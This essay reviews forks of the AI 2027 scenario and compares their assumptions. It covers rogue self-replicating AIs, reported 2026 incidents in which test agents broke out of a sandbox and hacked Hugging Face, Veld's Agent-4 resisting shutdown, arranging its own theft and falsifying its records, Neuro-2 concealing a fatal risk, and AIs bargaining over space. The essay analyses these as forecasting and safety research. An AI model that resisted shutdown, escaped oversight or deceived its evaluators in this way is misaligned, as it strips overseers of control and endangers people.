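| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Spreads as malware but stays fairly weak | Human-level AI arrives around 2029, and superintelligence takes much longer |

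Whether people detect the AI's escape turned out to be one of the main choices. If nobody notices, the AI can keep using the company's computers through the copy it left behind. If people notice, it loses that help and may face drastic measures, such as an attempt to shut down much of the world's computing. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an internet shutdown backfires because the companies that comply are the ones that weren't a problem.

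Ånestrand decided that people would notice, and that they would already have some experience with weaker rogue AIs, as in *AI and Leviathan*. Ånestrand thinks this preparation doesn't help much, because precautions designed for ordinary rogue AIs are little use against a superintelligence.

The other big choice was how an escaped AI gets stronger, since it needs compute and can no longer use OpenBrain's data centers. AI 2027 makes this easier than one would expect, because Agent-5 is much smaller than Agent-4. Under the plan in the preparatory post, Agent-4 would keep quiet to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips, and would develop Agent-5 somewhere else. It would probably have made some progress on Agent-5 before leaving. OpenBrain would send modified versions of Agent-4 to hunt the escaped one.

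An escaped AI also needs robots to replace human workers. Two of the four stories assume advanced robotics, and AI 2027's robots have only just become better than humans in October 2027. Ånestrand suspected that the world could by then build enough of them for a much faster takeover than in AI 2027's Race ending.

The post compared the stories' assumptions and wasn't meant to find the most plausible version. Such a comparison is useful to anyone writing a fork who will soon have no source material left to follow. It identified questions that Ånestrand had to answer in the second half, such as whether people notice and where the compute comes from, but it couldn't answer them. Ånestrand ended the post with several open questions, including whether governments would agree to a pause or speed up development to get an AI that could fight Agent-4.

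Ånestrand's fork also fixes the weak point in AI 2027's Slowdown ending, where Agent-4 lets the committee lock its shared memory. In the fork, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model and escapes. The AI Futures Project later made a similar change in its fork with a closer race.

### The supporting forecasts and the readers' objections

The full version is on Ånestrand's blog, *Forecasting AI Futures*. As in AI 2027, the story comes with supporting documents, and Ånestrand lists six.

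The Rogue Replication Capability Forecast covers when an AI could first survive and copy itself without help, which the story puts in early 2026. The Rogue Replication Initiation Forecast covers how the first wave could start, including ways other than the open release used in the story. The Rogue AI Count Forecast estimates how many rogue AIs there will be and where their growth levels off, which Ånestrand calls saturation. The Agent-4 Control Forecast covers the loss of control over Agent-4. The Regulation Analysis and Policy Preparation cover what governments do, which AI 2027's own forecasts leave out.

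In the *Musings* post, Ånestrand gave a 70% chance that self-replicating AIs would be spreading over the cloud before 2030, but found their effects much harder to estimate. The effects might be negligible, because the AIs face fierce competition for resources and have to stay hidden, or millions of AIs might do trillions of dollars of damage. Ånestrand said that probabilities for those outcomes would mostly reflect ignorance about how easily AIs can get resources and how hard they are to shut down.

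The forecast total of 1 million depends on those two unknowns, so it is much less certain than the claim that rogue AIs will exist at some point. A careful fork writer could have given a low and a high estimate.

One reader thought the fork underestimated the rogue AIs, which would get better at persuasion if they spent a long time at roughly human level, under selection pressure and without restrictions. They might gather cults, and the reader expected many of them to try to build a base of human supporters early on. Ånestrand replied that the effects had also seemed larger at the start of the project, before it became clear how few copies of a model as big as Agent-2 could run. Ånestrand added that some rogue AIs might well look for human followers, and that the AI rights movement was something like that.

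The reply addresses the number of AIs, but the objection was mostly about their influence. A few million AIs that are good at persuasion could matter more than many more that run scams. If 20% of people already support legal rights for AIs in April 2027, as they do in the fork, the movement is politically important, and its effect on the treaty is worth working out.

Another reader asked why OpenBrain doesn't intervene. Before or soon after a rival publishes a potentially dangerous model, OpenBrain could have its stronger Agent-2 test whether the model is misaligned or easy for terrorists to adapt. If the model failed, OpenBrain would lobby for a ban on open releases and might even get the rival's compute. If it passed, the model would be harmless and there would be no wave.

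The timing is a problem for this, because the open release comes in mid-2026 and Agent-2 only becomes OpenBrain's best model in January 2027. OpenBrain would learn less from a test by Agent-1. A ban would also come too late for weights that people had already downloaded, and it wouldn't bind developers in other countries. And a model can pass a test for misalignment and still go rogue in Ånestrand's sense, because most of the rogue AIs are following someone's instructions. But the reader is right that OpenBrain would have a strong commercial interest in laws against open models, and the fork could benefit from a scene in which it tries to get them passed.

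### What had happened by December 2026

In early 2025, Ånestrand planned to write one or two scenarios, wait a few months and see what came true. Enough time has now passed to check the fork's claims about 2026.

The timeline's earliest claim, that an AI capable of going rogue would exist by early 2026, has some laboratory support. Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 of them copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In June 2026, researchers presented a prototype of an AI-driven computer worm. Mogensen (2026) describes it in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* as learning while it spreads. The worm used an openly available model from 2025 and tools the researchers had made for it.

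Besides copying themselves, the fork's rogue AIs pay for their own computers and keep running while governments try to shut them down. These experiments didn't test those other abilities.

There is no sign of the wave itself. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four things people call rogue: breaking into a system, breaking out of one, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organization from the inside. AIs had done the first two by October 2026. Full escape, which is closest to Ånestrand's meaning, was still "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

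Other reports from that month also treat replication in the wild as something still to come. The AI company Anthropic warned that small models might soon spread by themselves between poorly secured household devices. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company had found that cheap TV boxes can run capable models. *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (IBTimes UK, 2026) says current systems were still unreliable at this. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), published at the end of October, also discusses self-replication as a future danger, and says it is less novel than it sounds.

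The fork's forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 was wrong, as far as anyone can tell. A few might exist undetected, since a rogue AI has every reason to hide. But in the fork, rogue AIs make the news within months and governments hunt them, and nothing like that has happened.

Anthropic's warning also points to a different kind of wave from the fork's, made up of small models on other people's devices. Ånestrand's limit of a few million comes from the size of Agent-2, which needs expensive rented hardware. Small models on other people's devices would need no rent or identity check. They would be much less capable than Agent-2, but there could be far more of them.

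The closest match for the fork's largest group, the money-makers, is a malicious agent that Fadilpašić (2026) described in late October in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The agent searched the internet for unprotected AI models and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. This was a single criminal operation that took over AIs other people were running. In another case, a swarm of open-source agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, argues that this incident and several others were wrongly labeled "rogue."

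The most serious incidents of 2026 came from the leading companies' own tests, which the fork doesn't cover. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and five days later a joint statement attributed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that thousands of agents had worked together through a secret message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages.

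The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience. Some of the agents it was testing, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos model, created fake profiles, attacked service providers and deleted the evidence, according to Fortune (2026).

In the fork, company models don't escape in 2026, and the danger comes from people who download a weaker model. This partly follows AI 2027, in which Agent-2 is mostly aligned and never tries to escape. Thomas Larsen, one of AI 2027's authors, has since told Axios, "We undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early" (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). A writer starting the same fork today would probably begin with a leading company's models escaping during a test.

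Skeptics object to calling any of this rogue, because the agents were pursuing goals people had given them. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, told Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that they "did exactly what they were trained to do". This is a fair criticism of some headlines, but it doesn't affect the fork, in which most rogue AIs are also pursuing goals people gave them. The July agents don't count toward Ånestrand's total because nobody has shown them setting up copies of themselves on outside computers and continuing to run there. In Sourbut's terms, they broke in and broke out but did not fully escape.

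The response was also slower than in the fork. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments around the world assemble teams within months, with OpenBrain's help. In reality, volunteers did much of the searching. Axios reported in September that members of a Discord server called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, although many of the finds lacked independent confirmation. OpenAI had acknowledged only one of the sites and was promising a framework for disclosing such events. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercises on losing control of an AI at a leading company had already shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

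The fork's mid-2026 wave of rogue AIs could still come later. The AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that pace, counting from April 2025, the wave would start around March 2027 and there would be 100,000 rogue AIs around September 2027. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September 2026 essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027.

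For now, the evidence counts mainly against Ånestrand's dates. The idea that an open release sets off the wave will be easier to judge later. If a model that can reliably support and copy itself has been free to download for a year and no population of rogue AIs has grown from it, something is wrong in the fork's account of how rogue AIs get money and compute.

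## A closer race between companies and an AI that resists shutdown

In Ånestrand's fork, Agent-4 escapes after a year of rogue AIs has already changed the world. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* assumes from the start that Agent-4 resists shutdown. The author deliberately changed two things, tried to keep most of AI 2027 as it was, and worked out what followed, which makes this the fork closest to a controlled experiment.

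The AI Futures Project's blog lists Steven Veld as the only author and 11 January 2026 as the date. Kastner, who wrote the fork about the power-hungry CEO, helped with the concept. Veld considers the events in the scenario the most likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had a large say in what happens, broadly agree that the events are at least plausible.

### Two main changes and three smaller ones

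Veld calls the two main changes "independent variables". One is how close the race is. Two of OpenBrain's American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only one month behind it, compared with three to nine months in AI 2027. Veld reasoned that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and would probably still be doing so a year later.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog counted four or five American companies at the frontier: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and possibly Meta. That fits Veld's premise better than AI 2027's single leader, but it doesn't show that the gaps are as small as a month. Veld's one-month gap is in how good each company's AIs are at AI research, which is hard to judge from outside.

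The other main change is that Agent-4 fights back when it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. The AI 2027 team had considered an escape and thought it unlikely, because people would eventually notice and the AI would lose more than it gained. But the AI Futures Project also gave three reasons why a misaligned AI might try to escape. It might struggle to build a successor that shares its goals. Getting caught might do it little harm if the company is in too much of a hurry to fix the copies it still has. And copies outside the company could act quickly, without waiting for human approval.

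Veld also acknowledges three smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI's ability to persuade and manipulate people matters more. The plot depends on all three. One company ends up with an aligned AI partly because alignment is easier. The government stops Agent-4 and reorganizes the industry within about a month because it is competent. The world signs a treaty largely because superhuman AIs persuade it to.

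A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the AI Futures Project also posted the scenario, was unsure which changes were the main ones. The commenter praised Veld for exploring two assumptions, Agent-4's resistance and a competent government, but did not list the close race.

Veld kept AI 2027's dates partly because the story depends more on the speed of the takeoff than on the year it starts. That speed also determines how much progress a one-month lead represents. With AI 2027's multipliers, a month of work produces about three months of ordinary algorithmic progress in January 2027 and about four years of it in September. A rival that stayed one month behind would therefore face a gap about seventeen times as large in September as in January. Veld's race is close only at the start, and by August both rivals are falling further behind.

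### How three companies become one

The three companies compete for customers and investors as well as research results, so they release strong models sooner than they otherwise would. In early summer, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses its drugs. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely needed, and four patients in intensive care die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that Neuro-2, which had earned its highest training scores for speed, knew about the risk and told nobody.

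Public anger over job losses is already high, and the deaths lead to protests in several states. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for security testing, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain.

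Elaris markets its AIs as reliable. When OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in streams of numbers, Elaris tries the same and finds that bad behavior becomes harder to catch, so it goes back to readable text, which slows its research. It switches only in the summer, once NeuroMorph's interpretability work helps it train a model that reasons in numbers without the bad behavior. That model, Elara-3, is the fork's aligned AI.

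Veld concludes from Elaris's case that honesty tends to preserve itself. Because Elara-2 is truthful about its own behavior, Elaris notices when the model starts to drift and can correct it before training the next one. Agent-4's goals also persist, but only because it deceives the people who could change them. Veld calls honesty's self-preservation brittle, since other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

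Elaris and NeuroMorph are both cautious and losing ground, so their CEOs start discussing a merger. They agree to it in October, when a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, as also happens in AI 2027. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, whose shareholders get 40% of the combined company.

It is easy to read this as evidence that competition makes AI safer, but Veld's commentary is more careful. Veld expects a close race to have three main effects:

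- Companies put less into safety, for fear of falling behind.
- They release powerful AIs earlier, which probably reduces the danger by alerting the public and the government.
- There are more kinds of powerful AI, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned, but also that at least one is not.

Veld gave little weight to companies cutting back on safety, because OpenBrain already devotes only 3% of its compute to safety in AI 2027 and has little left to cut. The fork therefore can't show how much harm a close race does by reducing safety work. If OpenBrain had started at 20%, closer rivals might well have pushed that down to 3%, and the same change could have produced a much darker story.

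### Agent-4 arranges its own theft

In September, Agent-4 predicts that OpenBrain may well discover its misalignment. It could copy itself to outside computers, but then it would lack enough compute, an alibi and a powerful ally. China's main AI, Deep-1, could provide all three. Agent-4 is heavily involved in OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and when Chinese hackers next try to steal its weights, it lets them succeed and hides the evidence. Nobody at OpenBrain notices, and the hackers don't know they had help.

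This is one of the fork's best ideas, and it has a basis in AI 2027 itself. In August 2027 of that story, American intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. This worry leads to nothing in either ending.

Deep-1 is also misaligned and expects American AIs to overtake it because the United States has more compute, so it secretly agrees to cooperate with Agent-4. The two AIs mix hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organization inside DeepCent so that neither can easily betray the other. Agent-4's research insights make Deep-1 much more capable, and DeepCent eventually renames it Deep-2.

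Meanwhile, the American president orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's AIs to test each other, supervised by the Department of Energy. In a week, the AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months. They search each other's memories and look for signs of sabotage and deception. Elara-3 grows more certain that Agent-4 is working against humans. Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out anything that looks suspicious in Elara-3's behavior. The human scientists find the results ambiguous.

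In Veld's view, the test shows what each kind of AI is good at. An aligned AI benefits from telling the truth, because false stories tend to contain inconsistencies. It can also get human help if people work out which AI to trust. A misaligned AI can do harm wherever attacking is easier than defending, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. Agent-4 later helps criminals so that governments will want its help with policing, a step Elara-3 would not take without asking.

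The government decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls, so the decision is easier than in AI 2027, where shelving Agent-4 means going back to a much weaker model. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, since Deep-2 is now nearly as good, but Agent-4 has already copied itself onto computers outside China.

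In November, the president sells most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. In the Slowdown ending, compute instead goes from the trailing companies to OpenBrain.

The amount of compute that then goes to safety is unclear. In the full text, Elaris spends 20% of its own compute on alignment and control, but in Veld's summary the figure is 20% of the nation's. If Elaris had half of the world's AI compute, as OpenBrain does in the Slowdown ending, and the United States had 70%, these shares would equal 10% and 14% of the world total.

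Agent-4 now publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against any government that uses Agent-4, but also sets aside 15% of American AI compute for countries that allow inspections of their data centers and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the offer and start using Agent-4.

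Veld's Agent-4 seeks governments as hosts because they have data centers and armies. In Ånestrand's fork, the shortage of compute limits how far a large model can spread. Veld's Agent-4 gets around this by finding hosts who already have compute and want to share it.

### The price of peace

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to a lot of military technology, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other. Waiting would make things worse for them, because the United States is using its compute to make Elara-3 far stronger than either of them.

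Agent-4 and Deep-2 push for a crisis. After Iran attacks an Elaris data center in the Gulf, Russia and China make threats, but Elara-3 advises Washington to make a deal, and the United States responds with restraint. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then give up on a world war and contact Elara-3 directly. They say they have the weapons to attempt a takeover and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree on 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 and 25% for Elara-3, which is acting for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

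These terms are surprisingly bad for humanity. According to Veld, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are nearly risk-neutral, so they value a 10% chance of getting everything about as much as a guaranteed 10%. They should therefore have accepted any deal that gave them noticeably more than a tenth of space, but they got three quarters. The fork explains that Elara-3 conceded this much because it hates the death and destruction a war would bring and because it is as cautious about large losses as the humans it represents.

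That explains why Elara-3 would accept 25% if it had to, but not why it had to, when the other side would have been better off with 20% than with a war. Most likely, Elara-3 didn't know about the 10% estimate and thought the threat was stronger than it was. A bargaining scene would have helped explain this. In the Slowdown ending, where the misaligned Chinese AI has no escaped Agent-4 to help it, the humans' AI gets most of space.

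The treaty requires new chips that can run only one approved AI, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then, inspectors must be able to check by eye that nobody is training a stronger AI. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hope that hidden compute is below 5% of the total.

Before the treaty, 13% of AI compute served customers outside the companies. Even if all of the 10% left after the treaty went to them, they would lose almost a quarter of their service. AI companies ration access, the economy is in disarray, and some people want to abandon the deal. The AIs in every country advise their governments to stick to it.

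### Why Consensus-1 came back

To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, which also appears in both endings of AI 2027.

| Ending | Who designs Consensus-1 | What it secretly does | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Two misaligned AIs | Serves both of them | They die in 2030 |
| Slowdown | One aligned AI and one misaligned AI | Divides space between the two | Their AI gets most of space |
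| Veld's fork | One aligned AI and two misaligned AIs | Divides space three ways | They keep Earth, and their AI gets a quarter of space |

Veld explains the return of Consensus-1 by arguing that cooperation often benefits everyone but needs some guarantee against cheating. In October, Agent-4 and Deep-2 can rely on each other because neither could win alone. That arrangement fails in December, because Elara-3 might soon become superintelligent and no longer need to honor a deal. Inspections and shutdowns keep the peace for some months, but they are too burdensome to sustain. The AIs therefore put themselves under a stronger AI, much as people accept a government that will stop their neighbors from robbing them.

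Veld was surprised to end up so close to the Slowdown ending after such a different middle. Two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, ran into problems. Veld acknowledges taking the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and doesn't know whether it reappears because of "a lack of imagination" or because of something real about how such conflicts end.

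The similarity to the Slowdown ending is weak evidence that AIs in this position would really build a Consensus-1. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose the events of both scenarios. Veld also thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. Veld chose the version in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model, so the similarity is partly a result of that choice. A version written by someone who had never read AI 2027 would be better evidence.

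Consensus-1 also has a problem that Veld mentions only in passing. Each of the three AIs has to be sure that the others haven't hidden anything in the design of an AI that will be stronger than all of them. The plot depends on how hard it is to give an AI the goals one wants, and Veld's AIs are not entirely confident that they have managed it. By then they are much better at alignment than humans, but they are also competing with each other.

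One reader doubted that humans would remain in charge even if Consensus-1 worked as planned. The reader expected the Oversight Committee to approve decisions too complicated for it to check, and eventually to have only the appearance of control. Veld's ending is darker than it looks, because leaders outside the small circle in Washington think they are signing a narrow arms control treaty, but Consensus-1 later helps to bring about a world order led by the United States.

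### Objections to the story

Kokotajlo likes the scenario "a lot" but finds the jump from global upheaval to a grand treaty within a few months "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes it seriously because the project's tabletop exercises often go this way. He says the United States could instead keep racing and win everything, or a third world war could break out.

Kokotajlo also concedes a flaw in AI 2027's Slowdown ending, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping. Humanity survives only in the Slowdown ending, which depends on Agent-4 giving in.

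A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog was not convinced by the deal, since to be believed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to reveal weapons they have been hiding. Veld replied that they lose little by this, because without a deal they would strike at once and leave Elara-3 no time to prepare. The same reader asked why other countries would sign. Veld thinks that they would be suspicious but have few alternatives, and that several superhuman AIs would be urging them all to agree. This answer depends on AIs being more persuasive, which is one of the supposedly smaller changes.

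The longest dispute was about whether anybody would care. One reader pointed to polls that ranked AI among the least important political issues, and to a survey in which only 28% of respondents correctly described how ChatGPT works. The reader guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident, not four, to change public opinion, and that even then people would demand a ban or a general slowdown rather than alignment research. Veld answered that job losses and widespread use would also alert people, and that the most drastic actions in the scenario come from the White House, not Congress. Veld conceded that an inadequate or misguided government response is quite likely.

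This is the most serious objection to the fork as an experiment. If a weak government is about as likely as a competent one, the government's competence should be a main variable. If the government hesitated for two more months, Agent-4 might still be running OpenBrain at the end of the year.

Another reader thought the fork neglected the fight over chips. Veld expects cyberattacks that damage hardware to be more attractive than bombing chip factories, since they provoke less outrage. In a longer draft, these attacks slowed AI progress by about 10%, which the reader considered too low. Veld had also thought about writing a separate scenario about Taiwan.

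Several smaller objections concern the speed of events. One reader asked why Agent-4, which is more capable than Deep-1, doesn't take over the organization the two form. Veld answered that the people at DeepCent trust their own AI more than an American one, so Deep-1 could have them shut Agent-4 down. But Veld agreed that a gradual merger would have been more sensible and said the merger was abrupt partly to keep the text short. In the comments on another copy of the AI Futures Project's post, one reader asked whether a merger of two top AI companies would violate antitrust law. The fork doesn't mention antitrust law, although a government this worried about China would probably allow the merger.

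Another commenter doubted that the government would destroy Agent-4, and thought it would be more likely to keep the weights as a secret weapon and announce a shutdown to calm the public. This would make a good further fork, in which the United States would have a reason to run the most dangerous AI in the world secretly and Agent-4 wouldn't need China to survive.

### Which change did what

Veld's fork differs from the Slowdown ending in two main ways, so there are four possible combinations.

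| | Agent-4 gives in to shutdown | Agent-4 resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain is well ahead** | AI 2027's Slowdown ending | No exact match; the *Rogue Replication Timeline* is the nearest |
| **Two rivals are a month behind** | No scenario | Veld's fork |

AI 2027's Race ending doesn't fit in either column because nobody tries to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 does resist in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, but that fork differs from the Slowdown ending in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of resistance.

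Only two of the four combinations have a written scenario, and those scenarios differ in both variables. The difference between their endings could therefore come from the close race, the resistance, or the two together.

Suppose that humans and their AI get 80% of space in the Slowdown ending, for which AI 2027 gives no figure beyond "most". They get 25% in Veld's fork, which is 55 percentage points less. The close race might raise their share by 10 points while the AI's resistance to shutdown lowers it by 65, or the race might lower it by 30 and the resistance by 25. Both accounts fit the two scenarios equally well, but they imply opposite things about whether rival companies are good for humanity.

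The closer race also contributes to Agent-4's resistance. The government is more willing to shut Agent-4 down because it can fall back on a rival's AI, and Agent-4 resists because it might be shut down. If the second company were far behind, Agent-4 might never have seen enough of a threat to leave.

Even the comparison with the Slowdown ending is imperfect, because Veld's three smaller changes also distinguish the two scenarios. Five changes that can each be made or not give 32 possible scenarios. Nobody will write all 32, but the two missing from the table are easy enough to sketch.

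In a close race without resistance, the story could follow Veld's until September. The government would then have the AIs test each other and shut Agent-4 down, and China would never receive it. DeepCent would still be working with what it had made from Agent-2. By late October, the United States would rely on Elara-3, which is aligned. In the Slowdown ending, DeepCent has caught up by December, and OpenBrain has no aligned model until January 2028. Humanity would probably do better than in either existing scenario if alignment is as easy as Veld assumes.

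If OpenBrain were well ahead and Agent-4 resisted shutdown, things would probably go much worse. Agent-4 would arrange its own theft, and by late October China would have an AI nearly as good. OpenBrain would shut down its own copies of Agent-4 and go back to weaker models, as it does in the Slowdown ending. For several months, the United States would have no aligned AI to negotiate for it and no quick way to catch up. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have much better odds than 10% and less reason to offer a deal.

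If these sketches are right, the AI's resistance to shutdown causes nearly all the harm in Veld's fork, and the close race limits the damage by supplying an aligned AI in time. But that assumes one of the three companies succeeds at alignment. If all three failed, the government would have to choose among three misaligned AIs.

The version with OpenBrain well ahead would be the better one to write first. It needs only the companies already in AI 2027, and it would show whether humanity still survives the Slowdown ending if Agent-4 behaves as Kokotajlo now thinks it would.

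## Changing the balance between the United States and China

In Veld's fork, OpenBrain's American rivals are closer behind it than in AI 2027, but China still lags. Yitz and Krym instead ask what happens if a war over Taiwan takes away America's advantage in chips. The Slowdown ending depends on that advantage, because OpenBrain can stop to fix its AI only if DeepCent doesn't overtake it in the meantime.

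### Where America's lead comes from

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. By August 2027 its share is 10%, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, while American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain by then, but its research moves at half the pace, mainly because it lacks compute.

Many readers thought this underestimated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) replies to them. The best chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on equipment from America and its allies. Since 2022 the United States has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Smuggling and loopholes weaken the ban, but the project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected those shares to last through 2027.

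In AI 2027, the United States has five times as much compute as China but leads by only a few months, because many American companies share that compute. The project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5–10% and China's DeepSeek barely 1%. In the story, China has 15% of the world total and pools 10 percentage points of it in one national effort. The leading American company grows to 15–20%, which is only one and a half to two times as much as the Chinese effort has.

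The concentration of each country's compute therefore matters as much as the total. In a fork where China failed to pool its compute, DeepCent would have a few percent of the world's supply. In a fork where the US government merged the American AI companies in 2026, OpenBrain would have an overwhelming advantage a year before the committee's vote.

The project also argues that Chinese talent can't make up for the missing chips. In its takeoff model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25 times, because they run out of compute for experiments. It concludes that two to four times as many researchers would barely matter. That doesn't quite follow, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If every doubling helped equally, each would add about 38%, and four times the talent would nearly double the speed, which would offset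 much of OpenBrain's two-to-one advantage in compute. The project argues more convincingly that China may have no such edge in talent, since America recruits researchers from all over the world and ideas leak between companies.

The case for America also depends on when the takeoff happens. The project didn't expect China to make large numbers of advanced chips before the early 2030s, or before the late 2030s if America enforced its controls properly. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came only in the 2030s. China's lead in energy would also matter more by then.

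*Why America Wins* puts China three to six months behind the United States through 2028, compared with two months in AI 2027. Two months is the better choice for a fork, since that is the US lead when the committee votes.

### A war over Taiwan

Yitz posted *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* on 6 April 2025, days after AI 2027 came out. It begins with a trade war that sinks OpenBrain's stock. By the end of 2025, smaller AI companies have collapsed and people are talking about a second Great Depression. In early 2026, America loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. OpenBrain makes do with the chips it has, because its ruined competitors can't threaten it.

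China decides that it can't catch up using its mostly old or smuggled chips, so it invades Taiwan in late 2026. The United States protests but doesn't fight, partly because it no longer imports much from the island. TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory so that China can't use it. Both superpowers start building a replacement, which will take more than four years. Meanwhile, the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain may use for itself, and China pools all its chips.

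In early 2027, DeepCent has a model called A1 that is somewhat better than its best human researcher. Training it took more than 90 days on most of the company's servers, so DeepCent can't build anything much bigger. It had hoped that thousands of copies would work like thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think so much alike that researchers compare them to about ten extremely fast colleagues. A1 only triples the speed of research, and by the end of the year progress has become very slow. The story ends with activists hoping to use the lull to get a treaty between the two countries.

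Yitz calls the difference from AI 2027 political, which is true of the trade war, the invasion and the limit on OpenBrain's chips, but much of the ending depends on a technical claim about A1's copies. In AI 2027, Agent-2 also triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027, but the multiplier reaches 10 by June. Yitz's multiplier stays at three because the copies' ideas are too similar. One commenter on *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* called this assumption very questionable and an important crux. If a company could get its copies to think differently from one another, the loss of Taiwan would slow the takeoff but not stop it.

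The effect on chips is easier to believe. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also predicts that a shooting war would destroy much of Taiwan's chipmaking, and that the main result would be everyone losing access to it. China might capture some of TSMC's technology, but it would have trouble getting the engineers to cooperate. However, the post predicts less disruption to China's own chip production. If that is right, the years after 2027 would favor China, and Yitz's story stops just before them.

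### Why a delay is not an outcome

Kokotajlo thought Yitz's scenario was plausible and the best entry so far, though it stopped too soon for the prize. He asked Yitz to continue it through 2028 and 2029 and to say when human-level AI would arrive and how things would turn out for humanity.

The missing continuation matters because everything that makes AI 2027 dangerous is still there at the end of Yitz's 2027. Both countries have AIs close to the level of good human researchers, China can steal American models almost at will, nobody has solved alignment, and both sides are building chip factories as fast as they can. The scenario shows that the question of whether losing Taiwan would save humanity would come up later, but it doesn't answer it.

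The story's figures also suggest that progress would continue. DeepCent's researchers think they can make their AI about 100 times more efficient before they reach theoretical limits. The cost of compute halves during 2027, and at that rate a hundredfold improvement would take between six and seven years. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency would match nearly four years of that growth.

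Krym made a rough estimate for an even harsher case, in which OpenBrain gets no new chips after May 2025. By May 2030, its existing computers would have done as much computation as OpenBrain does by March 2027 in AI 2027. If OpenBrain also took over its American rivals' compute, the total by May 2030 would match that of October 2027, the month of the committee's vote. The loss of Taiwan would therefore postpone the vote by about two and a half years, by which time China would have spent those years building its own chip industry.

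Anyone finishing Yitz's fork would have to decide who completes a chip factory first and whether the treaty happens before then. In *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the two countries make a deal in 2029, which would fit Yitz's dates quite well.

### Krym's calculation

In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (2025), Krym tried to work out how much of its lead America would lose. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The post compares invasions of Taiwan in March and November 2026.

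In Krym's model, an AI company's ability k grows at the rate k′ = √C · f(k), where C is the company's compute and f(k) is the boost it gets from the AIs it already has. Because the boost depends only on ability, two companies that reach the same level must have accumulated the same total of √C over time. So Krym can compare when they reach that level without knowing how strong the boost is.

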